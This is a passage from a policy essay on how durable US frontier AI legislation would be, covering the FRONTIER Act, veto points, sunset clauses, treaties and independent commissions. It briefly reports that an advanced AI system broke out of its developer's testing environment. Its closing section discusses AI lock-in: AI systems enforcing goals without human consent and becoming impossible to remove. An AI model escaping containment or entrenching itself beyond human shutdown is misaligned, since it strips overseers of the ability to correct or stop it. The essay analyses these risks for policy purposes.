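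The Senate's record so far gives little reason to expect them. Senators from both parties had been drafting their own bill, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that it might not be introduced before the election. Republicans also stopped attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which any one of them can refuse, so these objections don't show how a full vote would go.

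Committees could be as much of an obstacle as the parties. House leaders sent the July bill to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. In the Senate, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a separate framework for catastrophic risks from Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee. There is also an outline for a SAFE AI Act. A chair who prefers one of these proposals can decline to schedule the Obernolte-Trahan bill. Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, and Van Hollen a joint committee of both chambers. Such a committee could speed up legislation if it settled disputes between the existing committees, but it would add a veto point if every AI bill also had to pass through it.

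Trump's position is the hardest to predict. In September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax," then signed an accord on frontier safety with leading AI executives on the 29th. He has been more consistent about state laws. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The White House has been skeptical of strict duties on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

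These positions leave room for a trade, and the July bill roughly makes it. Democrats would get mandatory audits and reports, and the president would get one set of rules. Trahan's November revisions would make the bill more attractive to Democrats and to states, but they would leave state laws in place and drop the single set of rules, which is what Trump has most clearly asked for. The bill would also limit his power to restrict models himself. If he accepts neither the audit and reporting duties nor that limit, he has little reason to sign the revised bill.

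If the president vetoed the bill, public pressure might still persuade enough Republicans to override him. The Quinnipiac University poll that Newsweek cited found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban, and voters who want them may not care how their senator votes on a particular bill.

### What a later government could undo

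Suppose the July bill became law in 2027, and in 2028 a party that opposed it won the White House and both chambers of Congress, but with fewer than 60 senators.

| Part of the bill | What it would take to remove or weaken it |
|---|---|
| Frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports | House, 60 senators and president |
| Preemption of state laws | House, 60 senators and president |
| Minimum contents of a framework | A new Commerce rule |
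| Computing threshold | A Commerce rule to raise it; a new law to lower it |
| Licensed verifiers | Commerce could decline to license any |
| Fines | Federal officials could decline to seek them |

The new government could not repeal the basic duties by simple majority unless it abolished the filibuster. Reconciliation would not help much either, because fines on a few AI companies would raise so little money that the parliamentarian would probably consider their budget effect incidental.

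But it could do a good deal without Congress. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, predicts that the office will be weak and underfunded. The June draft would instead have established the existing testing center, CAISI, in law.

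The verifier requirement is the part of the bill most vulnerable to inaction by the Commerce Department. Developers need not hire a verifier until a year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take on the work. The bill requires Commerce to write licensing rules within 180 days, but if it never approved an applicant, the duty would never begin. The yearly audits avoid this problem because they start a year after enactment and the auditor needs no license.

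State attorneys general could enforce the law if federal officials would not, but they would first have to opt in under procedures written by the Under Secretary. Under the bill, the Under Secretary "may" write these procedures but is not required to. A hostile appointee could leave them unwritten and argue that nobody had validly opted in. An appointee who arrived after the procedures were final would have more trouble, since withdrawing a finished rule requires notice, comment and reasons that satisfy a court.

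The Under Secretary may raise the threshold by rule but can't lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods, even though these are a reason to lower it. Only Congress could bring models that fell below 10²⁶ operations back under the law. The bill is therefore exposed both to the drift that affects the state laws and to the risk that California avoided by not giving an agency control over the threshold.

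If Congress enacted the bill in the middle of 2027, the rules on frameworks and verifiers would be due around the start of 2028. A new Congress in 2029 could use the fast-track procedure of the Congressional Review Act to overturn only rules completed since roughly the summer of 2028. Rules finished on schedule would be too old for that procedure, but agencies often miss such deadlines.

Preemption would be much more durable than the duties that were meant to justify it. It would apply immediately, while frameworks and audits would not be due for a year and Commerce would have up to six months to set up a channel for incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress could displace state law before the federal methods exist. If a later administration enforced the federal duties loosely, states would still be unable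 to fill the gap. Making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed would remove most of this danger.

### Who gains and who pays

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He said Social Security spreads both widely, because nearly everyone pays in and expects to collect. Retirees defend their pensions because they notice cuts, but AI rules have no comparable group of beneficiaries to defend them.

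Rules on frontier AI spread their benefits across the whole public and place the burden on a handful of companies. Wilson called the politics of such laws entrepreneurial, because somebody has to mobilize people who have little individual reason to organize. His examples included the car safety law of 1966, which followed Ralph Nader's campaign against the carmakers. Scandals and accidents help, and supporters of the FRONTIER Act have had several to draw on. In the sponsors' July announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Republican Erin Houchin noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August a Democratic sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking new language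 on containing models.

Wilson's categories apply to provisions as well as whole laws. Preemption by itself gives a large benefit to a few developers and spreads the burden across people in states that might have wanted stricter rules. Wilson called this client politics, and it usually favors the few. The July bill combines the two, which may be the only way to get both through Congress.

A law of the entrepreneurial kind is most at risk once public alarm has faded. People whose lives were saved because an audit prevented an accident never find out, so none of them write to Congress to defend the audit. The companies still have to pay for compliance, and they still employ lobbyists.

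How hard developers would fight the rules depends on how much the rules would cost them. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue can easily pay for an auditor and a team to write reports, but it would lose far more if an emergency order withdrew its best product. Developers will therefore probably tolerate the reporting duties and concentrate on opposing the emergency powers and the verifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI have already asked for some form of regulation, but general support commits them to little. Their response to a bill that lets outsiders judge their safeguards will be better evidence of their position.

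### Who might defend an AI law

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), political scientist Eric Patashnik studies what happened to reforms of this type after Congress enacted them. He argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and leads people to invest in the new one. His clearest example of success is the 1978 deregulation of airlines. Congress closed the agency that had set fares, and airlines rebuilt their routes around hub airports, so going back would have been expensive. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the committees that granted the breaks remained in place, and Congress soon began granting new ones.

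By that standard, auditors are the most promising defenders of an AI law, because the law would create their work. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, has praised the July bill's auditing provisions, according to Capitol Releases. Financial auditing is a rough precedent. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required outside auditors to check listed companies' internal controls. It later exempted small companies and many newly listed ones but kept the rule for large ones. But investors also wanted those checks, and AI auditing has no equally organized group of users.

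AI verifiers would also depend on very few clients. The bill requires them to be independent of the industry, yet the developers would hire and pay them. The verifiers might lobby much harder to keep the law than to have it enforced strictly.

Developers that have already complied could be stronger allies, but their support would depend partly on preemption. Under the July bill, repealing the whole federal law would bring the state laws back into force. A developer that disliked the federal rules might still prefer them to three or more sets of state rules. If the federal rules were only a minimum, the state laws would apply either way, and repeal would mean one regulator fewer. Trahan's revisions would thus protect the states' power to act but remove the industry's best reason to defend the statute. Developers would still have some reason to defend it, because repeal would also remove the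 limit on the president's power to restrict models.

Insurers are a more speculative case. An insurer that covered AI developers could use audit reports to set premiums, and might then want the audits to continue. But the July bill does not require developers to carry insurance or make them liable for the harm their models cause, so it would create little new business for insurers.

AI companies' employees could also have become defenders of the law. The June draft protected workers who reported dangers, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the draft's best-designed part. The July bill lets anybody report an incident in confidence but no longer protects workers from being fired for it. Restoring that protection would give a small, well-informed group a personal stake in the law, much as a pension does for retirees. California's protections would probably survive preemption,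 because retaliation is not among the three subjects the bill covers.

Public alarm about AI may be enough to pass a law in 2027, but it would be a poor basis for keeping one in 2035 unless accidents keep happening. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, however, and voters angry about their electricity bills may not care about safety audits. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare article, observes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

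### The complaint against too many vetoes

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, calls the American system a "vetocracy." In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argues that the system gives organized groups so many places to stop a law that government can't act on problems most people want solved. The AI bills of 2026 fit this description fairly well. Congress had passed none of them by early December, despite public accidents, overwhelming support for some kind of rule and a bill with sponsors from both parties.

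The usual reply dates back to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the president's veto in *The Federalist* by arguing that preventing a number of bad laws would amply make up for losing a few good ones. The changes made in the seven weeks between the June draft and the July bill offer some evidence for this view. The sponsors needed support from both parties, critics told them what was wrong with the draft, and several thought the second version much better. A majority able to pass the June text at once might have kept its broader preemption.

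Delay is also more valuable when mistakes are hard to correct. A country that can amend its AI law every year can start with a poor one and fix it later. In the United States, a law that allows a threshold to rise but not fall might go unamended for a decade. This is a reason to write the law carefully, but also to require fewer approvals to amend it, which is closer to Fukuyama's view than to Hamilton's.

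Hamilton's reply also assumes that blocking a law leaves things as they were. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two models off the market without a new law. While the bill is stalled, the department keeps that power without the deadlines, hearings and written findings the bill would require.

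## Laws that end unless renewed, and other ways to make reversal easier or harder

Veto points favor whatever happens if lawmakers do nothing. Most laws stay in force by default, so the approvals needed for repeal protect them. But a law with an expiry date, or a program that needs new money every year, ends by default, and needing the same approvals makes it harder to keep. Opponents can end it by preventing a vote, which is usually much easier than winning one.

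### An office that lost its money

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members on the likely effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 reports and papers over two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Critics complained that its reports came too late and duplicated other agencies' work. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, especially after it cast doubt on President Reagan's missile defense plan.

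Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and ended the office's funding, which had been $22 million a year. According to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), the House had voted to move the office's work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, and the Senate had voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment to save the office. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close it. Their decision was part of a bill funding the whole legislative branch, which members had to accept or reject as a single package, according to AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995).

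Forty-five senators could have filibustered a bill to repeal the 1972 law, but filibustering the spending bill would not have given the office the new money it needed.

Congress never repealed the law, so reviving the office would mainly take an appropriation and new appointments to its two boards. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final act left the money out. House members asked for funding again in a May 2025 letter published by CSRL (2025). If the office's funding had been permanent, veto points would have protected it in 1995, but now they help keep it closed. Demand for the office has probably also fallen, because Congress told its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, to do some of the same work.

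### A ban that expired

The 1994 federal ban on certain semiautomatic weapons and large magazines had a sunset clause that ended it after ten years. The ban's sponsors accepted the clause because they needed the votes, according to KRCU's *Banning Assault Weapons Now Much More Difficult, '94 Aides Say*.

In March 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban, as Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 958* records. Senator Dianne Feinstein had promised "the mother of all filibusters" if repeal reached the Senate floor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House Assault on Weapons Ban*. President Clinton said he would veto a repeal. The Senate took no action, and the ban stayed in force.

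By 2004 the ban's supporters needed a new law to keep it in force. In March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. Republicans then abandoned their own bill, which failed 90 to 8, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Senate GOP drops gun bill* reported. President George W. Bush had said he supported an extension, but House leaders never held a vote on one. The ban expired on September 13. Although most senators had voted for an extension six months earlier, Bill Frist, the Senate Republican leader, had told reporters that letting the ban expire was consistent with "the will of the American people," according to The GW Hatchet's *Assault weapon ban expires* (2004).

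The assault weapons ban survived a House majority's attempt to end it in 1996 but expired in 2004 even though a Senate majority wanted to keep it. Opinion in Congress had changed somewhat in between, but it mattered more that the burden of passing a bill had shifted from the ban's opponents to its supporters. A 1986 ban on civilian sales of newly made machine guns had no expiry date, and Michigan Public's *The Decades-Old Gun Ban That's Still On The Books* (2013) found it still in force 27 years later. That ban might have lasted even with an expiry date, because it was part of a law that the National Rifle Association wanted.

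The spatial model helps explain how far a sunset clause can set back a law's supporters. In the earlier example, the filibuster pivot protected a statute at 60. If that statute expires, the status quo falls to 0, and Congress can then pass a new law between 50 and 55 over the president's veto, only 5 to 10 points below the old one. But if the president and the veto pivot were both at 10, the new law would have to be below 20.

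The model also implies that a weaker version of the weapons ban should have passed in 2004. But it leaves out control of the agenda, and House leaders who preferred no ban could get that outcome by not scheduling a vote.

Sunset clauses don't always end a policy. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, point to President Bush's tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which were due to expire in 2010. Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. Letting them lapse would have raised taxes on most households, and few politicians wanted the blame. A large constituency improves the odds of renewal but doesn't guarantee it. The enhanced health insurance credits had millions of beneficiaries and still expired at the end of 2025.

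### Leaving a treaty

Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without the two-thirds Senate vote needed to join them. In 1972 the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building national missile defenses. Either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.

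Thirty-two House members sued over the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. A federal judge dismissed the case, finding that they had suffered no personal injury and that the dispute was a political question for the other branches to resolve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002). The members decided not to appeal (Arms Control Association, *No Appeal in ABM Treaty Case*, 2003).

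The courts had come closest to settling the question in 1979, after President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed the consent of the Senate or of Congress. The appeals court disagreed, requiring fewer approvals for leaving a treaty than for joining one. It warned that a two-thirds requirement would keep the country in a treaty even if the president and "two-thirds of the Senate minus one" wanted to leave. The Supreme Court threw out that decision too, but no majority agreed on the reason.

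Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, has proposed a "mirror image rule" under which leaving an international agreement would need the consent of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, describe the idea as compelling but untested. In January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the UN climate treaty, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. Nevitt and Patel argue that the 1992 vote still stands, so a later president could rejoin without another Senate vote. Another lawyer, quoted in SEEC's *US will stand alone outside world's climate treaty*, thinks rejoining may be extremely difficult without the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

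If Nevitt and Patel are right, a treaty becomes much like an executive order once the Senate has approved it, because each new president can leave or rejoin it. A treaty on frontier AI would then be hard to join the first time but easy to leave. Other countries would have reason to ask for something more durable, such as a federal statute that imposes the same obligations and would remain in force if a president left the treaty.

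### Design choices for AI rules

The people who draft an AI law can choose what happens to it if legislators take no further action. The table shows how some common choices change the approvals needed to end or weaken it.

| Design | If nobody acts | Who can end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent statute | It continues | House, 60 senators and president together |
| Statute with a sunset clause | It expires | The House, 41 senators or, unless overridden, the president |
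| Agency with yearly funding | Its money runs out | The same, by refusing to fund it |
| Agency with permanent funding | Its money continues | House, simple Senate majority and president, through reconciliation |
| Commission with removal protection | Its members stay | Usually the president, since 2026 |
| Threshold that updates by formula | It keeps adjusting | House, 60 senators and president together |
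| Statute requiring two-thirds for repeal | It continues | Probably the same as for any permanent statute |

Yearly funding is a bigger weakness than the table suggests, because Congress usually combines many agencies' money in one large bill. A senator who supports a small AI agency is unlikely to block the whole bill to save that agency. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI, the government's AI testing center, into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But an authorization only permits later spending. A future Congress could leave the law in place and provide no money, as past Congresses have done with the Office of Technology Assessment.

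Permanent funding means that an agency doesn't need Congress to approve its budget each year. This protects the agency from inaction in Congress, but not from new legislation or from a director who doesn't want the agency to do much. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve. In 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. Later that year, Republicans cut the maximum the bureau could draw almost in half in a budget law they passed through reconciliation.

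### Independent commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the last century, Congress could protect a regulator by putting a commission in charge and letting the president remove its members only for causes such as neglect of duty. A new president who disliked the commission's policy had to wait for members' terms to end.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and that the president must control such power. By that reasoning, an AI commission that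 licensed or fined developers would almost certainly be exercising executive power.

The same day, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition." A new AI regulator would have no such tradition. A purely advisory body might have a better case for protection because it would not regulate anyone, but it could not enforce the law.

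Congress can still require the Senate to confirm commissioners, set a quorum (the number of members who must be present to act), or require more than a simple majority for decisions. If no more than three of five commissioners could belong to one party and every decision took four votes, a president's appointees could not repeal an existing rule without a vote from the other party, even if the president dismissed everyone else.

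But the commission would also need those votes to adopt new rules. A president could stop an AI commission from acting by dismissing enough members to leave it without a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump removed one of its members. Such voting rules therefore protect a finished regulation much better than they protect an agency's ability to approve new models or respond to accidents.

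### Why politicians insulate agencies

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that groups in power design agencies knowing that opponents may later control them. They therefore limit an agency's discretion with detailed procedures and keep politicians at a distance. Opponents whose support is needed during drafting add their own restrictions, often to make the agency less effective. In Moe's view, this helps explain why agencies can be so badly suited to their tasks.

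Rui de Figueiredo, another political scientist, later showed in a formal model that fear of losing power isn't always enough to make a group insulate its policies. Insulation makes a policy less valuable to the group, so one that expects to win most elections may do better without it. Suppose a policy is worth 10 points to a group in each term it is in force, but only 7 if the group adds enough restrictions for it to survive under opponents. Without insulation, opponents suspend the policy whenever they win. A group that expects to govern four terms out of five averages 8 points per term without insulation and 7 with it. A group that expects to govern one term out of five averages 2 without it and 7 with it, so it has far more reason to insulate the policy.

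Levinson and Sachs describe a possible example from 1946, when Democrats in Congress backed the law that still governs how federal agencies make rules. According to one account, the Democrats expected to lose the White House in 1948 and wanted to stop a Republican president from quickly undoing the New Deal. They won that election, so their own president had to follow the new procedures.

Insulation also fails if the next majority can simply remove it. In 1801 the defeated Federalists created new federal judgeships and filled them with allies. The new majority abolished them the following year. It needed no Federalist votes because there was no filibuster to overcome.

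Supporters of AI rules may do best to insulate a regulator while public alarm is high, since they may not have the votes later. But a president who signs such a law accepts limits on himself as well as on his successors, and he has less reason to accept them now that the Supreme Court has given him control of most commissions.

### Whether one legislature can bind the next

A legislature might also try to entrench a law, making it harder to change than an ordinary one. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) gives the example of a statute that bans bicycles from a park and can be repealed only by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A later majority could get around this by repealing the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban. The drafters could prevent that by making the requirement apply to its own repeal.

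Most constitutional lawyers think such a requirement would not bind a later Congress. In 1879 the Supreme Court let Ohio move a county seat that an earlier legislature had "permanently established" in the town of Canfield, reasoning that every legislature has the same power as the ones before it. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), argue that an entrenched statute would work like a constitutional amendment that had not gone through the amendment procedure.

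Posner and Vermeule want to abandon the rule against entrenchment. They point out that every statute already affects later legislatures, because it stays in force until someone gathers the votes to repeal it. They regard this default as a compromise between stability and flexibility. If Congress can shorten a law's life with a sunset clause, they see no reason it shouldn't be able to lengthen it. Entrenchment could help a government make believable promises, for example to lenders, who might charge less interest if repudiating the debt took a supermajority.

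The comparison with sunset clauses is only partly convincing. A sunset can obstruct a later majority, as it did in 2004, but that majority can still keep the policy by passing an ordinary bill. Under an entrenched law, even a bill that both chambers passed and the president signed would fail if it fell short of two-thirds. Critics also argue that later legislatures know more than earlier ones. That objection is especially strong for AI, since a Congress in 2035 will know far more about the technology than one in 2027.

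Levinson and Sachs question why courts object to formal entrenchment while ignoring political methods that can achieve the same result, which they call functional entrenchment. Franklin Roosevelt used no special voting rule when he designed Social Security so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. In their hypothetical example, a coalition could protect a climate law by creating tradable emissions permits, so that companies holding valuable permits would defend the system, or by giving power to an agency likely to remain sympathetic.

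A later majority can undo a functionally entrenched policy if it is willing to spend the money and accept the political damage, as Thatcher's government partly did with SERPS. Under a formal two-thirds rule, a minority could block the change even if the majority were willing to do both. For AI rules, Congress can count only on functional methods, because courts probably wouldn't enforce a supermajority requirement.

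California law allows a kind of formal entrenchment. The legislature generally can't amend or repeal a statute that voters adopted by ballot initiative unless voters approve the change or the initiative itself allows it. Supporters of frontier AI rules could use an initiative to protect the rules from lobbying in the state capital, but this would also make mistakes in the text harder to correct, and Congress could still preempt the whole law.

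### Durability and correction

Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, describes a tension between stability, which helps people plan, and the wishes of current majorities. Stability also becomes less useful when technology changes quickly. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that new developments make a technical requirement wrong, the chance that it is still right after five years is about one in three (0.8⁵).

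Some parts of an AI law become outdated more slowly than that. A duty to report serious accidents, or a ban on firing employees who warn about dangers, should make sense for many kinds of AI, while a computing threshold or a required safety test may not. There is a good case for making the duties permanent and the technical details easy to change, although opponents can sometimes use the details to leave the duties with little effect.

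A formula could update a computing threshold without a vote, much as Social Security benefits follow prices. Veto points would then help keep the law's coverage current by making the formula hard to repeal. Congress would have to choose whether the formula should track a fixed level of danger or the largest training runs. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year. A threshold that always covers models as capable as those trained with 10²⁶ operations today would fall to about 10²⁴ after four years, and might bring in hundreds of small companies. A threshold that covers only the ten largest training runs would keep the number of companies small, but would exempt a dangerous model once ten larger ones existed. A mistake in the formula would be as hard to repeal as any other part of the statute.

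The European Commission can change the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act unless Parliament or the Council objects, so an update takes effect if neither acts. This lets the Commission respond to new evidence that no formula accounted for, but it also makes the law depend more on who runs the Commission.

A sunset clause is the simplest way to force lawmakers to reconsider a law. James Madison warned in 1790 that regular expiry would lead to "the most violent struggles" between people who wanted to keep a law and those who wanted to change it. Expiry also doesn't guarantee a real review. Congress has repeatedly extended TANF without updating its basic grant. If an entire AI law expired during a dispute over one clause, companies could stop reporting accidents even though most lawmakers wanted the reports to continue.

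Drafters can reduce that risk by attaching the sunset to the provisions that would do the most harm if they lasted too long. Emergency power over AI models and preemption of state laws are both good candidates. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have limited preemption to three years.

### Institutions that might not need continuing consent

Every institution discussed so far depends on people. The Office of Technology Assessment closed when its funding stopped, even though its statute remained. Officials retire or refuse orders, and each generation has to be persuaded to continue what the last one began. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the work people can, could remove this dependence.

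*AGI and Lock-in* argues in three steps that AI could let an institution preserve its goals for a very long time. First, the institution could digitally store a detailed description of its goals, with enough copies to correct any errors. The description could include AI systems able to judge how the goals apply to situations the founders never foresaw. Second, other AI systems could carry out those judgments. These systems would not age, and the institution could compare them with the original copies to detect any change in their aims. Third, the institution would have to protect itself from disasters, rebellion and foreign attack, which would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up and defend it. A summary of the paper concludes that, under these conditions, such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of goals "for at least millions,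 and plausibly trillions, of years."

This would lock in policy much more firmly than a filibuster can. When the Senate blocks repeal, a determined public can still elect different senators, and an agency can run out of staff. If AI systems enforced the policy without needing anyone's cooperation, the public could no longer stop them by refusing to cooperate.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is technically possible, and treat its likelihood and desirability as separate questions. Their argument depends heavily on AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, which developers do not yet know how to guarantee. Lock-in could still occur if developers fail to solve that problem, because powerful systems with unintended goals might be just as hard to remove.

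The world's main powers also probably wouldn't agree to create such an institution. Each would be giving up its ability to change course later, so their approval may be the hardest of all to obtain. But they might not have to approve it in one decision. Governments could gradually hand over policing, defense and administration to AI systems, with good practical reasons for each step, until they could no longer take those functions back.

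The claim about millions of years is nearly impossible to test, since no human institution has lasted even a hundredth as long. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, which takes the claim seriously, calls its own earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and lists lock-in among the weakest parts of a longer argument about AI's importance. *AGI and Lock-in* is more careful, but it still has to reason about technology and rivals that nobody has seen.

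A much shorter period would matter for policy. If AI systems kept enforcing a rule for thirty years after most people wanted to drop it, that would already be lock-in. Legislators could guard against this by making any power they give to AI systems expire unless people vote to renew it. That would work only if the systems stopped when their authority ran out, so somebody would have to be able to shut them down.
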